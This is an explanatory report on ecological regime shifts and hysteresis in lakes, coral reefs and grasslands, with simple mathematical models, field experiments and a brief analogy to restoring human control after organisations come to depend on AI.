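# Reversing regime shifts in lakes, reefs and grasslands, and what the record suggests about restoring human control after AI dependence

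## Regime shifts and why they can be hard to reverse

Some ecosystems undergo large, abrupt changes that last even after the cause has gone. Ecologists call these changes regime shifts. The textbook case is a shallow lake that receives nutrients, chiefly phosphorus, from farmland and towns. For years the water stays clear and plants cover the bottom despite the extra nutrients. Then algae turn the water green and most of the plants disappear. Even if the authorities clean up the inflow until nutrients return to a level the lake used to tolerate, the water often stays green. In the classic account of this pattern, *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001) reported that clear water comes back only at nutrient levels substantially below those at which the plants collapsed, as happened in the Dutch Lake Veluwe.

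Because of this gap, a restoration plan that aims for the old nutrient level may use up its budget and leave the lake as green as before. Managers cannot tell from the green water alone whether the plan needs more time, a deeper cut in nutrients or a different remedy.

### The folded curve

A regime is a characteristic state of a system, kept in place by the system's own feedbacks. A feedback is a loop in which a change acts back on itself. Positive feedback enlarges the original change, and negative feedback counteracts it. A regime can still fluctuate, as plankton and fish numbers do from year to year in any lake, and Scheffer and colleagues concede that "dynamic regime" would be more accurate than the usual term, "stable state". Pressure is the outside condition that drives the shift, such as nutrient supply, fishing or grazing.

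A regime shift can be drawn on a graph with pressure on the horizontal axis and the state of the ecosystem, such as the share of a lake bed covered by plants, on the vertical axis. For many ecosystems, the graph is a single line that falls from upper left to lower right, either gently or with a steep drop in the middle, and each level of pressure has exactly one state. For the lake that stays green, the line folds back on itself. The upper branch (many plants) starts at low pressure and runs right until it ends at a tip. The lower branch (few plants) starts at high pressure and runs left beneath the upper branch until it ends at its own tip. A dashed line slants through the gap between the branches and joins the two tips.

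The tip of the upper branch is the collapse threshold, the level of pressure at which the desired regime disappears. The tip of the lower branch is the return threshold, the level to which pressure must fall before the desired regime comes back unaided. Between the two thresholds the lake has alternative stable states, meaning that either regime can persist under the same outside conditions, and the lake's past determines which one it is in. The dashed line is the divide between them. A lake above it moves up to the clear branch, and a lake below it moves down to the green one.

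A system shows hysteresis when its return threshold is lower than its collapse threshold. Overshoot is the gap between the two, as a percentage of the collapse threshold. If a lake collapsed at 100 units of phosphorus and recovered at 60 (invented figures), the overshoot would be 40 per cent. In some cases the degraded state can persist even at zero pressure, so no reduction in pressure would reverse the shift.

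Writers use these terms differently. Beisner, Haydon and Cuddington (2003), in *Alternative stable states in ecology*, argue that a system can have alternative stable states and still recover along the same path by which it changed, so hysteresis is common but not required. *Resilience and Resource Management* defines hysteresis loosely, as a system's tendency to persist in one of its regimes. That definition would include systems that are merely slow to change, and the difference between slowness and hysteresis is important later in this report.

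The diagram also shows why collapse is often a surprise. As pressure rises, the lake's condition hardly changes along the upper branch, but the dashed line gets closer from below, so a smaller shock can push the lake across it. Ecologists call the size of the shock that a regime can absorb its resilience. Decades of fishing had lowered the resilience of Caribbean reefs by removing most of the fish that eat seaweed, which left sea urchins as the main grazers. When a hurricane broke up the corals in the early 1980s, the urchins kept seaweed off the bare rock and corals began to resettle. Then a disease cut urchin numbers roughly a hundredfold, and seaweed overgrew the reefs.

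If a storm tips a lake early, the lake collapses at a pressure below its true collapse threshold. Field measurements of the gap between collapse and return then underestimate the overshoot.

### What holds each regime in place

In a shallow lake, plants help keep the water clear enough for their own growth. They take up nutrients, hold the sediment down, and shelter water fleas, tiny animals that graze on algae, from fish. Scheffer and colleagues use three assumptions to show how this produces two regimes at the same nutrient level. They assume that water gets murkier as nutrients rise, that plants make it clearer at any given nutrient level, and that plants vanish once murkiness passes a critical value. At an intermediate nutrient level, a lake with plants stays just below that value and keeps them, while a lake without plants is above it and cannot grow any.

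Feedbacks also keep a lake in the green regime. Without plants to hide in, water fleas are eaten by fish, and few are left to graze the algae. *Regime Shifts, Resilience, and Biodiversity in Ecosystem Management* (Folke, Carpenter and colleagues, 2004) describes how bottom-feeding fish, which multiply as nutrients rise, uproot plants and stir up mud while they search for food. Waves also lift the bare sediment, which holds phosphorus from earlier years. The release of this phosphorus into the water after the outside supply has fallen is called internal loading. Folke and colleagues also describe a feedback in deeper lakes, which Scheffer and colleagues thought might respond more smoothly. Dead algae sink and rot, using up the oxygen in the deep water. Without oxygen, iron releases the phosphorus it had bound, and the phosphorus feeds more algae.

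On coral reefs, corals and seaweed compete for space on the rock. *Positive Feedbacks Enhance Macroalgal Resilience on Degraded Coral Reefs* reports that established seaweed slows the growth of young and adult corals, reduces their reproduction, kills some with chemicals, carries coral disease, and deters young corals and young fish from settling. Grazing fish can stop seaweed from taking hold early on, but often cannot stop it later. Seaweed that grows faster than fish eat it forms dense stands that hinder browsing fish, and mature seaweed may be less palatable than young growth. A fish population large enough to keep bare rock free of seaweed may therefore be far too small to clear an overgrown reef.

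The kinds of fish on a reef matter as well as their number. Folke and colleagues distinguish three groups. Grazers remove seaweed, scrapers crop algae and sediment closely enough for coral larvae to attach, and a third group breaks down dead coral skeletons and exposes firm rock. Recovery can stall if a reef lacks one of these groups, even when the others are plentiful. *Macroalgae size refuge from herbivory promotes alternative stable states on coral reefs* acknowledges a dispute over whether most reefs are in the range of conditions where two regimes are possible.

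In savannas, the key feedback loop depends on fire. Grass that grows in wet years becomes fuel, and fires late in the dry season kill shrubs or burn them back to the ground while the dormant grass survives. Folke and colleagues describe what happens when heavy grazing removes that fuel. Drought and high livestock numbers kill the perennial grasses, and the next good rains bring up a mass of woody seedlings. If ranchers remove all their animals at this point, enough grass still grows to carry a fire, and the land stays open. If grazing continues, the shrubs soon become able to suppress the grass on their own, and removing every animal no longer brings the fires back. The thicket lasts until the shrubs reach full size and start to die, which can take 30 or 40 years.

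On drier land, whether vegetation can recover depends on the soil. Plant cover lets rain soak into the topsoil, where roots can use it. On bare ground, more rain runs off, and wind and water carry away the remaining topsoil. Seedlings then face harsher conditions than the earlier plants did, so vegetation that could survive once established may not grow back.

### Hysteresis, lag and permanent loss

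Hysteresis is only one possible reason why an old regime has not returned after pressure was reduced. Pressure may still be above the return threshold, in which case the system will remain in its current regime as long as pressure stays at that level.

The system may instead be recovering slowly. This lag, a delayed recovery along the same path as the decline, can look exactly like hysteresis in a short record. *Community assembly* shows how easily the two can be confused. In its simulated plant communities, strong feedback between plants and soil increased the number of alternative stable states, whereas low mortality increased the number of alternative transient states, which are differences between communities that last a long time and then fade. In *Manipulating the strength of organism–environment feedback increases nonlinearity and apparent hysteresis*, an experiment with microscopic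 predators and prey, reducing gas exchange widened the gap between the outward and return paths of dissolved oxygen. But the change was continuous, with no jump between two regimes, and the experimenters attributed the gap to mechanisms other than strong positive feedback. A gap between the two paths is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of separate regimes.

Recovery may also need something that the site no longer contains. Suding and Hobbs (2009), in *Threshold models in restoration and conservation*, note that a fragment of habitat with no source of native seed can permanently lose its ability to recover. They also describe a widely used scheme in which degradation first changes the mix of species and later the site itself, for example through severe erosion or salt in the soil, and the later damage is harder to undo. In some cloud forests, an extreme case, the trees capture moisture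 from passing clouds, and once people fell them the ground can be too dry for a forest to grow. Suding and Hobbs count a missing seed source as a new alternative state created by people, but it is still worth distinguishing from hysteresis because the remedies differ. A meadow without seeds may benefit greatly from sowing, but not from a further cut in grazing.

The three explanations predict different results from the same actions:

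| Explanation | Hold pressure at a level the old regime once tolerated, and wait | Cut pressure further | Push the system itself towards the old regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | No recovery | Recovery below the return threshold | Lasting recovery, if the push crosses the dashed line |
| Lag | Slow recovery | Recovery, though the cut was not necessary | The same recovery, sooner |
| Permanent loss | No recovery | No recovery | Recovery only if the push supplies what is missing |

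The word "wait" in the table is difficult to define. Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, set a minimum by counting a regime as stable only if it lasts at least until all the organisms present at the start have been replaced. In the strictest test, an experimenter raises the pressure and then lowers it, slowly enough for the system to keep up at each step, and checks whether collapse and return happen at different levels. An experimenter can also disturb the system once and watch whether it goes back, or start identical plots from different states and watch whether they converge. These last two tests can detect alternative states only at pressures between the collapse and return thresholds, so a negative result at one pressure does not rule out alternative states at others.

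A full turnover takes weeks for plankton but longer than most monitoring programmes last for trees, and Suding and Hobbs regard the requirement as impractical for many managers. By this standard, a savanna thicket that gives way to grass when its first generation of shrubs dies is a very long lag, because the thicket has not replaced itself, although 40 years of shrubs may be effectively permanent to a rancher.

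Pressure also needs to be defined carefully. If a lake stays green for fifteen years after a treatment plant cuts its phosphorus supply, the cause could be a lag or hysteresis, though either would look like hysteresis when plotted against the supply. If old phosphorus is leaking out of the sediment and that stock is running down, the delay is a lag, because the water has not yet had a low phosphorus level to respond to. If the green regime itself keeps the phosphorus circulating, through stirred-up mud or oxygen-starved deep water, the delay may be true hysteresis. Measuring phosphorus in the water and sediment, as well as in the inflow, helps to tell the two apart.

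### Two ways back

Suding, Gross and Houseman (2004) observe in *Alternative states and positive feedbacks in restoration ecology* that restoration has traditionally meant bringing back the old conditions and leaving the rest to natural succession. On the diagram, this moves the system left along the pressure axis. The alternative is to change the state of the system directly, which moves it straight up. Beisner and colleagues picture the system as a ball in a landscape with two valleys. Bringing back the old conditions reshapes the land until the ball rolls back, while direct intervention carries the ball over the ridge.

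The best-known direct intervention is biomanipulation, a change to a lake's food web, usually by removing fish. With fewer fish, water fleas recover and eat the algae, the mud settles, and plants get enough light to return. Scheffer and colleagues report that a severe but temporary cut in fish numbers can bring a lake into a lasting clear state if nutrient levels are not too high. In the diagram, the upper branch does not exist at pressures above the collapse threshold, so the lake returns to its previous state. Below the threshold, the intervention has to move the lake as far as the dashed line, which gets closer as pressure falls. Cutting the pressure first therefore makes the intervention easier, even when the cut is too small to work alone. For reefs, Scheffer and colleagues could not name any event known to bring about the return from seaweed to coral.

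Whether something counts as an outside pressure or as part of the system is partly a matter of definition. Beisner and colleagues use fishing as an example. A fleet that catches the same share of fish whatever the state of the stock acts as an outside pressure, while one that responds quickly to changes in the stock is better treated as part of the system.

### Why the question arises for dependence on AI

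A similar loop could form where people hand work to AI systems. Suppose an accounts department lets an AI system keep the books. The staff stop practising, new recruits never learn, and the firm needs the system more each year. Switching it off would not immediately restore the lost skills. AI dependence, the condition in which people or organisations can no longer do a task adequately without AI, might therefore have a return threshold, or it might only have a lag while people retrain. The likeness is still a hypothesis, and AI use differs from phosphorus from a farm in that it responds quickly to falling skill, so it is less of an outside pressure. Losing skill is also different from losing human control, which is people's ability and authority to direct, replace or stop the AI systems that do a task. The firm's directors may still be able to change supplier when nobody on the staff can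 do the accounts by hand. Elsewhere, staff may keep all their skills but have no authority to stop the system. Training can rebuild the accountants' skills, but it does little for people who lack that authority.

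## Mathematical models of collapse and return

A single equation for the phosphorus in a lake is enough to produce the folded curve and calculate the overshoot. Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999) used such an equation in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change* to work out how much phosphorus farms and towns should release into a lake when both the polluting activity and clean water have value.

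### One equation for a lake

Let P be the amount of phosphorus in the water. Rivers and drains supply phosphorus at a rate L. The lake loses it at a rate sP, through the outflow and by settling to the bottom, so doubling the phosphorus doubles the loss. The sediment also returns some phosphorus to the water. Together these flows give

dP/dt = L − sP + rP²/(m² + P²)

where r is the fastest rate at which the sediment can release phosphorus and m is the level of P at which release reaches half that rate. The last term traces an S. It stays near zero in clean water, climbs steeply around m and then levels off at r. The draft book chapter *Regime Shifts in Lakes* (2003) explains the shape for deep lakes by how long the bottom water goes without oxygen, which is almost never in a clean lake and nearly all summer in a heavily polluted one. Shallow lakes recycle phosphorus by other routes, but Mäler,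 Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, use the same equation for them.

Choosing convenient units reduces the four constants to two. Measure phosphorus in units of m (x = P/m), supply in units of r (a = L/r) and time in units of m/r. The equation becomes

dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

with b = sm/r. The pressure is a. The loss rate b describes the lake itself, and it is high where phosphorus washes out or settles quickly compared with the sediment's capacity to send it back.

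The lake is in a steady state when dx/dt is zero, so a = bx − x²/(1 + x²). Plotted with a on the horizontal axis, this is the folded curve turned upside down, because x measures phosphorus instead of plants. The two thresholds are at the tips of the two branches, where the curve turns back on itself. The slope of a with respect to x is zero at these points, which gives b = 2x/(1 + x²)².

### Three kinds of lake

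The right-hand side of that condition starts at zero, peaks at 3√3/8 (about 0.65) when x is about 0.58, and then declines. If b is above 0.65, the curve never turns back, so each level of supply has one steady state. If b is below 0.65, the curve has two turning points, the collapse threshold at lower x and the return threshold at higher x.

The return threshold can also fall to zero or below. With no supply, a green steady state requires b = x/(1 + x²), which never exceeds 0.5. A lake with b below 0.5 can therefore stay green on recycled phosphorus alone. At b = 0.45, any lake with x above 0.63 settles at 1.60 even if the supply stops completely.

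Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock accordingly sort green lakes into reversible, hysteretic and irreversible, where "irreversible" means only that cutting the supply cannot restore them. Solving the equation for several values of b gives these thresholds:

| Loss rate b | Collapse threshold | Return threshold | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.120 | 0.119 | 1% |
| 0.60 | 0.102 | 0.090 | 12% |
| 0.55 | 0.083 | 0.047 | 43% |
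| 0.52 | 0.074 | 0.020 | 73% |
| 0.50 | 0.067 | 0 | 100% |

When the loss rate b falls by 13 per cent, from 0.60 to 0.52, the overshoot rises sixfold. The return threshold drops by 78 per cent and the collapse threshold by 28 per cent. If a manager believes that b is 0.60 and cuts the supply to 0.090, but b is really 0.52, the supply is still above even the collapse threshold, and the lake has no clear-water state to return to.

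Errors of this size are easy to make because b combines three quantities that are each hard to measure. Mäler and colleagues note that estimates of the constants vary considerably between lakes. *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management* (Carpenter, Brock and Hanson, 1999) reports that uncertainty dominates the cost-benefit analysis even where decades of good data exist. *Probabilistic Estimate of a Threshold for Eutrophication* (Carpenter and Lathrop, 2008) uses 30 years of phosphorus budgets to estimate the threshold for Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, and expresses it as a probability distribution instead of a single number.

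Estimates of b can be too high or too low. In simulations by Carpenter, Brock and Hanson, they could become too high after a long spell of low phosphorus, which encouraged people to release too much of it. Someone who fits a straight-line model to a lake with recycling underestimates b and may set a needlessly strict limit.

The full effort is also greater than the overshoot, because most green lakes receive more phosphorus than the amount that tipped them. In an example from Mäler and colleagues with b = 0.6, two communities share a lake and each pursues its own interest. One possible outcome is a green lake with a phosphorus supply of 0.211. To clear it, the communities must cut the supply to about 0.090, which is 57 per cent below the current level, although the overshoot is only 12 per cent. Once the water is clear, they can let the supply rise to 0.100, the best level in this example,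 but that is only 2 per cent below the collapse threshold.

Cutting the phosphorus supply further also speeds recovery. At b = 0.52, phosphorus spends about two time units in the water before it washes out or settles. If the supply stops completely, a lake that starts at x = 1.4 takes about 31 time units to get down to 0.4. If the supply falls only to 0.015, a quarter below the return threshold, the same recovery takes nearly 80. A monitoring programme could easily record such a lake as a failure while it was still recovering.

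### Pushing the lake past the unstable state

When the lake with b = 0.52 has a constant supply of 0.05, between the two thresholds, it has a clear steady state at x = 0.13, a green one at 1.31 and an unstable one at 0.58, which is a point on the dashed line in the earlier diagram. Between 0.58 and 1.31, supply and recycling exceed losses, so phosphorus rises to the green state. Between 0.13 and 0.58, losses are greater and phosphorus falls to the clear state. To restore a green lake, a treatment that removes or binds phosphorus must therefore take out at least 56 per cent of what is in the water, after which the level keeps falling without further treatment. The minimum is 72 per cent at a supply of 0.07 and 36 per cent at 0.03.

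If the supply is above the collapse threshold of 0.074, no treatment of the water lasts, but the relapse can be slow. With a supply of 0.08, a lake that treatment has brought down to x = 0.1 takes about 40 time units to climb back to 0.6, about 20 times as long as phosphorus normally stays in the water. It spends most of that time near x = 0.3, where gains and losses almost balance. With a supply of 0.15, the same climb takes about six time units. Several years of clear water after a treatment therefore do not prove that the lake has returned to the clear regime.

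Some interventions change b instead. Mäler and colleagues mention doing this in an irreversible lake by changing the fish community. Raising b from 0.52 to 0.60 would lift the return threshold from 0.020 to 0.090, so a lake with a supply of 0.05 would clear without further help. If b later fell back to 0.52, the lake would stay clear, because 0.05 is below the collapse threshold of 0.074.

The equation is seriously flawed as a guide to timing because its sediment never runs out of phosphorus. *Can We Predict Thresholds Without Crossing Them?* (2003), another chapter of the same draft book, adds a second equation for the phosphorus stored in the sediment. As that stock builds up, the collapse threshold falls, and a green lake then needs several years of low phosphorus supply to recover. Adding the two equations together cancels the exchange between water and sediment, so only supply, outflow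 and permanent burial change the total phosphorus. With no supply, the total must fall, so a lake that could never recover in the simpler model does recover in this one, after a very long delay.

Carpenter, Brock and Hanson also modelled the phosphorus in farm soil. They expressed the pressure as the share of farms that use phosphorus heavily. In their numerical example, the green state becomes possible above a share of about 35 per cent and the clear state disappears at about 83 per cent, which implies an overshoot of 58 per cent. A manager who knew every constant exactly and allowed for random variation in runoff would still choose a share of 55 per cent. Both states are possible at that level, so an unusually large inflow sometimes tips the lake into the green state.

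### PCLake and lake type

PCLake, developed in the Netherlands, is a much more detailed computer model that follows nutrients, algae, plants and a simplified food web in a shallow lake. It has more than 100 changing quantities and more than 300 constants, far too many for algebra, so modellers find its thresholds by repeated simulation. *Predicting ecosystem state changes in shallow lakes using an aquatic ecosystem model* describes simulations of Lake Hinge in Denmark at 75 levels of phosphorus supply, from 98 per cent below the actual level to 50 per cent above it. At each level, the model ran for 60 simulated years from clear water and again from turbid water. If the two runs end in different states, both regimes can persist at that level.

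The gap in these models can be large. In the full ecosystem model in *Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes*, both regimes are possible between 1.3 and 3.7 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre of lake per day, so the overshoot is 65 per cent of the upper threshold.

PCLake mainly adds a link between the thresholds and features that a manager can measure or alter. Janse, de Senerpont Domis and colleagues (2008) ran the model for many kinds of lake in *Critical phosphorus loading of different types of shallow lakes*. The critical phosphorus supply was lower in lakes that were larger or deeper, or that held their water for longer. It was higher in lakes with more surrounding marsh or heavier fishing, and varied with the type of sediment. The predictions agreed roughly with field evidence.

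Janse and colleagues recommend cutting a lake's nutrient supply if it is clearly above the collapse threshold. If the supply is near that threshold, or between it and the lower threshold for recovery, managers can try to raise both thresholds, for example by changing the lake's depth or shoreline. If the supply is well between the two, managers can also intervene directly in the food web.

However, PCLake treats the lake as one well-mixed body of water, which is a doubtful assumption for very large lakes. Lake Scientist's *Alternative Stable States In Large Shallow Lakes* notes that researchers have repeatedly found alternative stable states in small lakes but are less sure about large ones.

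### Blue-green algae and a short shock

A different feedback can operate among the algae themselves. Thread-like blue-green algae, which are actually bacteria, fill many nutrient-rich shallow lakes and often persist after managers cut the phosphorus supply. Scheffer, Rinaldi and Mur (1994), in *On the Dominance of Filamentous Blue-Green Algae in Shallow Lakes*, studied the problem using field records and a model based on laboratory measurements. Across 103 shallow Dutch lakes, those with a larger share of blue-greens contained more chlorophyll, the green pigment that indicates how much algae there is, than others at the same phosphorus level. In individual lakes, blue-greens could be dominant or rare at the same phosphorus level.

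The model has one typical blue-green species and one typical green species competing for light and nutrients. Based on laboratory work, it assumes that the blue-green species has a lower maximum growth rate than the green one, dies more slowly, suffers less in murky water, and clouds the water more per unit of phosphorus in its cells. Blue-greens therefore create the dim conditions that favor them. In the model, any coexistence of the two species is unstable, so at intermediate phosphorus levels whichever is ahead at the start takes over.

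The lake's response to flushing with fresh water also has a fold. Both species lose cells to flushing, but the green species grows faster and so replaces its losses more easily. Above a certain flushing rate, only the green species can persist. If managers flush the lake hard enough for long enough, the green species takes over, and the flow can then return to normal without bringing the blue-greens back. Scheffer, Rinaldi and Mur therefore suggested a temporary "shock therapy". It works only if phosphorus is low enough for the green-algae state to persist at the normal flow, just as a treatment in the simpler lake model depends on the supply.

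They acknowledged that the model leaves out some factors that can let species coexist. Deep and shallow areas of a lake can favour different species, and mild mixing between them allows coexistence. Grazing by water fleas may also promote it, and some real lakes do contain a fairly stable mixture. They asked for experiments to test a more specific prediction, that the murkiness at which a lake switches should depend on the flushing rate.

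### Grazing on pastures and reefs

Imanuel Noy-Meir (1975) analysed pasture by comparing two curves, one for how fast the vegetation grows and one for how fast a fixed number of animals eats it. Growth is slow when there is little vegetation, fastest at intermediate amounts, and slow again when the pasture is full. Consumption rises with the amount of vegetation until the animals can eat no more. The amount of vegetation is steady where the curves cross, and they can cross more than once.

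*Universality of noise-induced resilience restoration in spatially-extended ecological systems* (2020) gives a later version of this model. With a growth rate of one, it reads

dV/dt = V(1 − V/K) − cV²/(1 + V²)

where V is the amount of vegetation, K is the amount on ungrazed land and c is the grazing pressure. If K is 10, the well-covered pasture collapses when c reaches 2.60 and returns when c falls to 1.79, an overshoot of 31 per cent. Just before the collapse, the land still carries 48 per cent of its ungrazed vegetation, so its appearance gives little warning. The fold exists only if K is above about 5.2, which means that in this model the more productive pastures are the ones that collapse abruptly.

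In this version, removing all the animals restores the pasture as long as some vegetation survives. The equation leaves out soil erosion and shrubs, so its overshoot does not apply to a savanna that has turned to thicket.

Peter Mumby and colleagues (2007) modelled a reef as three kinds of cover, namely coral (C), seaweed (M, for macroalgae) and short algal turf (T), which together fill the whole surface. With the constants relabelled to avoid confusion with the lake model, the equations in *Network resilience* (2020) are

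dM/dt = uMC + vMT − gM/(M + T)

dC/dt = wTC − uMC − zC

Seaweed spreads over coral at rate u and over turf at rate v. Coral spreads over turf at rate w and dies at rate z, and g is the total amount of grazing. The fold arises because the model divides g by M + T, the combined cover of seaweed and turf. As coral dies, the same fish have more algae-covered surface to graze, so they visit each patch less often and more seaweed survives.

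The thresholds mark the points at which a few patches of one kind of cover can start to spread through the other. With illustrative values of u = 0.1, v = 0.8, w = 1 and z = 0.44, a reef without seaweed settles at 56 per cent coral and 44 per cent turf. A new patch of seaweed on that reef expands at a rate of 0.1 × 0.56 + 0.8 × 0.44 = 0.41, and grazers remove it at a rate of g/0.44, so it spreads only if g is below 0.18. On a reef without coral, new coral can spread only if g is above 0.39.

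Grazing must therefore rise to more than twice the level at which the coral was lost. If the remaining fish cannot graze that much even when fully protected, a fishing ban alone will not bring the coral back. But replanted coral could persist with g between 0.18 and 0.39, provided there was enough of it to put the reef on the recovery side of the divide.

### What the models can establish

All these models show that a few well-understood processes can produce hysteresis, but not that a particular lake, pasture or reef has it, because the fold depends on the shape of a curve the modeller chose. If the S-shaped recycling term in the lake equation is replaced with x/(1 + x), which rises quickly at first and then levels off, the fold disappears and every positive level of supply has exactly one steady state. People who know the same lake can disagree about this shape. *Collective management of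 environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021), a modelling study of Lake Bourget in France, allows for group members who believe that recycling is already substantial at low phosphorus levels.

Monitoring a lake may not reveal its thresholds in time to act on them. *Can We Predict Thresholds Without Crossing Them?* simulated a manager who measured phosphorus in the water and sediment every year, refitted a model and adjusted the phosphorus supply. Although the simulations made the task easier than it would be in practice, the manager could rarely locate the collapse threshold without crossing it, and the most informative experiments caused a collapse. The return threshold is probably no easier to find, since it depends on how the green lake responds to a phosphorus supply lower than any it has yet received.

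A more detailed model can also change how researchers interpret a stalled recovery. A team led by Paul Hanson built a long-term model of Lake Mendota from four decades of data. The UW-Madison Center for Limnology's *Researchers Identify Five "Phases of Recovery" for a Nutrient Polluted Lake* reports that Hanson regards resistance to improvement as a possible stage of recovery, not necessarily a sign that the nutrient cuts have failed. The simple lake equation can produce the same stall whether the nutrient supply is above the return threshold or slightly below it. An experimenter who can lower the pressure in steps and wait at each one has a better chance of telling these cases apart.

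## Experiments that apply a pressure and then remove it

Pressure is easy to raise and lower in a simulated lake, but in a real lake or meadow researchers have to add fertiliser, stop adding it and keep measuring for years. The effort is worthwhile because other evidence is often inconclusive. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) concluded that field observations can hint at alternative stable states, but that a sound diagnosis also needs experiments and models. A sudden change in a long record may instead be a steep response that would reverse along the same path, or part of a slow natural cycle. Schröder and colleagues cite the northern Pacific, where longer records showed that changes ecologists had often described as regime shifts were part of a regular cycle.

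### What an experiment has to do

The strictest test raises and then lowers the pressure on one system. The pressure has to go past each threshold, because a system exactly at a threshold barely changes. However, an experimenter can show that the two thresholds differ without finding the second one if the pressure falls back below the level that caused the collapse and the system still does not return after a long enough wait.

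Comparing separate tanks at different pressures cannot replace applying a pressure and then removing it. In one experiment, researchers gave different amounts of nutrients to water plants in tanks of about 3,000 litres, and floating ferns and algae outcompeted the plants at the higher levels. The researchers never lowered the nutrient level in any tank, so Schröder and colleagues judged that the experiment could not have detected hysteresis.

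Some experiments keep the pressure at a single level and either start plots in different states or disturb them once. These tests are reliable only if conditions are equal across the plots. On rocky shores in the Gulf of Maine, experimenters cleared patches of mussels and seaweed to see whether each would grow back, but differences in water movement could explain why mussels held one place and seaweed another. Experimenters can also set up identical replicates and see whether they drift into different states by chance.

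Every design also needs to allow at least one full turnover of the organisms. On one shore, the original community had not returned 13 years after experimenters removed the starfish and large seaweed. This is weaker evidence of a lasting shift than it seems, because the species involved live for about two decades and the seaweed was still creeping back over the mussel bed from the sides.

### The experiments before 2005

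Schröder and colleagues found 35 experiments that used one of these designs. They rejected 14 as tests, mostly because the experimenters had stopped too soon.

| Kind of test | Alternative states found | Not found | Unsuitable as a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise and lower the pressure | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Disturb the system and watch for recovery | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Start from different states | 6 | 2 | 5 |
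| Watch identical replicates drift apart | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The only conclusive experiment that both raised and lowered the pressure used baker's yeast. Over 50 hours, the experimenters changed the rate at which fresh liquid flowed through the culture, which switched it between a steady state and regular oscillations. When they returned the flow to the rate at which the culture had first switched, it did not switch back.

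Of the 21 conclusive experiments, 13 found alternative states, including 10 of the 12 in the laboratory but only 3 of the 9 in the field, so the overall proportion is a poor guide to nature. None of the three conclusive marine experiments found any. Schröder and colleagues could not say why. Laboratory communities are often artificial and sheltered from bad weather, which might otherwise keep pushing a system out of one of its states. Field experiments are also harder to do well, so they may miss alternative states that exist.

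Of the three positive field results, one closely resembles a restoration project. Geese had grazed parts of an Arctic salt marsh bare, and researchers fenced the geese out of 25-square-metre plots. Although this removed the grazing pressure completely, the vegetation had not returned thirteen years later. Other studies of the marsh point to a feedback through the soil, which becomes saltier when it loses its plants.

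By contrast, in an experiment in a dry grassland that had turned to shrubs, grass returned to a plot that had been without cattle for 39 years, but not to one without them for 20. Researchers with only the 20-year plot might have reported an alternative stable state. Schröder and colleagues counted the experiment as evidence against one, reasoning that the shrubs live for about 40 years. However, they estimated that lifespan after the fact, and the comparison is valid only if the two plots were otherwise alike.

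### Stopping the nutrient supply to Peter Lake

Peter Lake, in the Upper Peninsula of Michigan, covers 2.7 hectares and normally has clear, slightly brown water. *Long-term studies and reproducibility* (Pace, Carpenter and Wilkinson, 2019) describes nine summers between 1993 and 2015 in which researchers fertilised the whole lake. They added 4 to 20 times its natural phosphorus supply of about 0.3 milligrams per square metre per day, usually from early June to late August.

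In 2015, researchers planned to stop adding nutrients to a lake as soon as it showed signs of an approaching algal bloom. From 1 June they added 3 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre per day, along with nitrogen, and compared the lake with neighbouring Paul Lake, which they left alone. They had decided in advance which statistical signs would make them stop. One was a rise in autocorrelation, a measure of how closely each reading resembles the one before it. In theory, autocorrelation rises as a system loses resilience, because the effects of small disturbances take longer to fade.

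The team stopped adding nutrients after 28 days because the warning signs had appeared. The University of Virginia, where project leader Michael Pace works, reported that the algae quickly declined and conditions became similar to those in the unfertilised lake. A third lake, which continued to receive nutrients, developed a large bloom more than two weeks after the warning.

This result shows that a prompt halt can work, but it is weak evidence about a lake that has been green for years. The team deliberately stopped early, after adding about a third as much phosphorus as in the previous summer. The bloom may also have been a different kind of change from the fold in the lake equation. Batt, Eason and Garmestani (2019), in *Time scale of resilience loss*, compare the bloom to models in which rising nutrients turn steady populations of algae and their grazers into repeated cycles. They treat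 this change as distinct from the fold, which they simulated separately. In their fold simulation, the lake collapses at a phosphorus supply of about 1.00 gram per square metre per year and returns at 0.52, an overshoot of 48 per cent. Nobody has measured comparable thresholds in Peter Lake.

The summers in which the researchers did not stop fertilising early are more informative about reversal. If the lake had retained the added phosphorus, its water should have contained more the following spring. Pace and colleagues found an average of 13.7 milligrams per cubic metre in springs after fertilisation and 13.3 in other springs, a difference well within the margin of error. By this measure Peter Lake behaves like a reversible lake, even after five fertilised summers in a row. But a lake below farmland may have received phosphorus for half a century, and in the models more phosphorus in the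 sediment lowers the collapse threshold and delays recovery.

Peter Lake also responded inconsistently to the same pressure. In 2013 and 2014, the researchers added phosphorus at rates that had caused heavy algal growth in earlier years, but much less algae grew. The water was unusually brown in both summers, and a statistical model of the weekly data linked browner water to less algae. The material that coloured the water may have blocked light or tied up nutrients. A threshold measured in one summer may therefore be wrong for the next, and a manager could mistake a run of brown-water years for a successful cut in nutrients.

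### Letting fish back onto a reef

Experimenters can stop grazing on part of a coral reef by caging it, and restore grazing by removing the cage. *Phase Shifts, Herbivory, and the Resilience of Coral Reefs to Climate Change* (Hughes and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment on the Great Barrier Reef that used roofless cages, 5 metres square and 4 metres tall, to keep out the larger fish. *Sargassum*, a large brown seaweed, grew in the cages, and the reef there became much less able to regenerate after coral bleaching.

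*Sleeping Functional Group Drives Coral-Reef Recovery* (Bellwood and colleagues, 2006) reported that when fish regained access to reef overgrown in this way, the seaweed fell within eight weeks to the level of plots that had never been caged. So on this reef, at its normal level of grazing, the seaweed regime could not sustain itself.

Unexpectedly, a single species of batfish, *Platax pinnatus*, did most of the clearing. Biologists had thought it ate invertebrates. Parrotfish and surgeonfish, the usual targets of reef protection, were not responsible, and the 43 plant-eating species on the reef played only a minor part. Bellwood and colleagues concluded that the species that prevent a shift may be unable to reverse one.

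This makes it harder to treat pressure as a single quantity, because a reef could regain all its parrotfish and still stay overgrown if it lacked batfish. *Patterns and implications of spatial covariation in herbivore functions* (2025), a survey of the lagoons around Moorea in French Polynesia, therefore measures grazing on bare rock separately from browsing on tall seaweed. According to the paper, earlier research focused more on preventing a shift to seaweed than on reversing one.

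### Two starting points in Moorea

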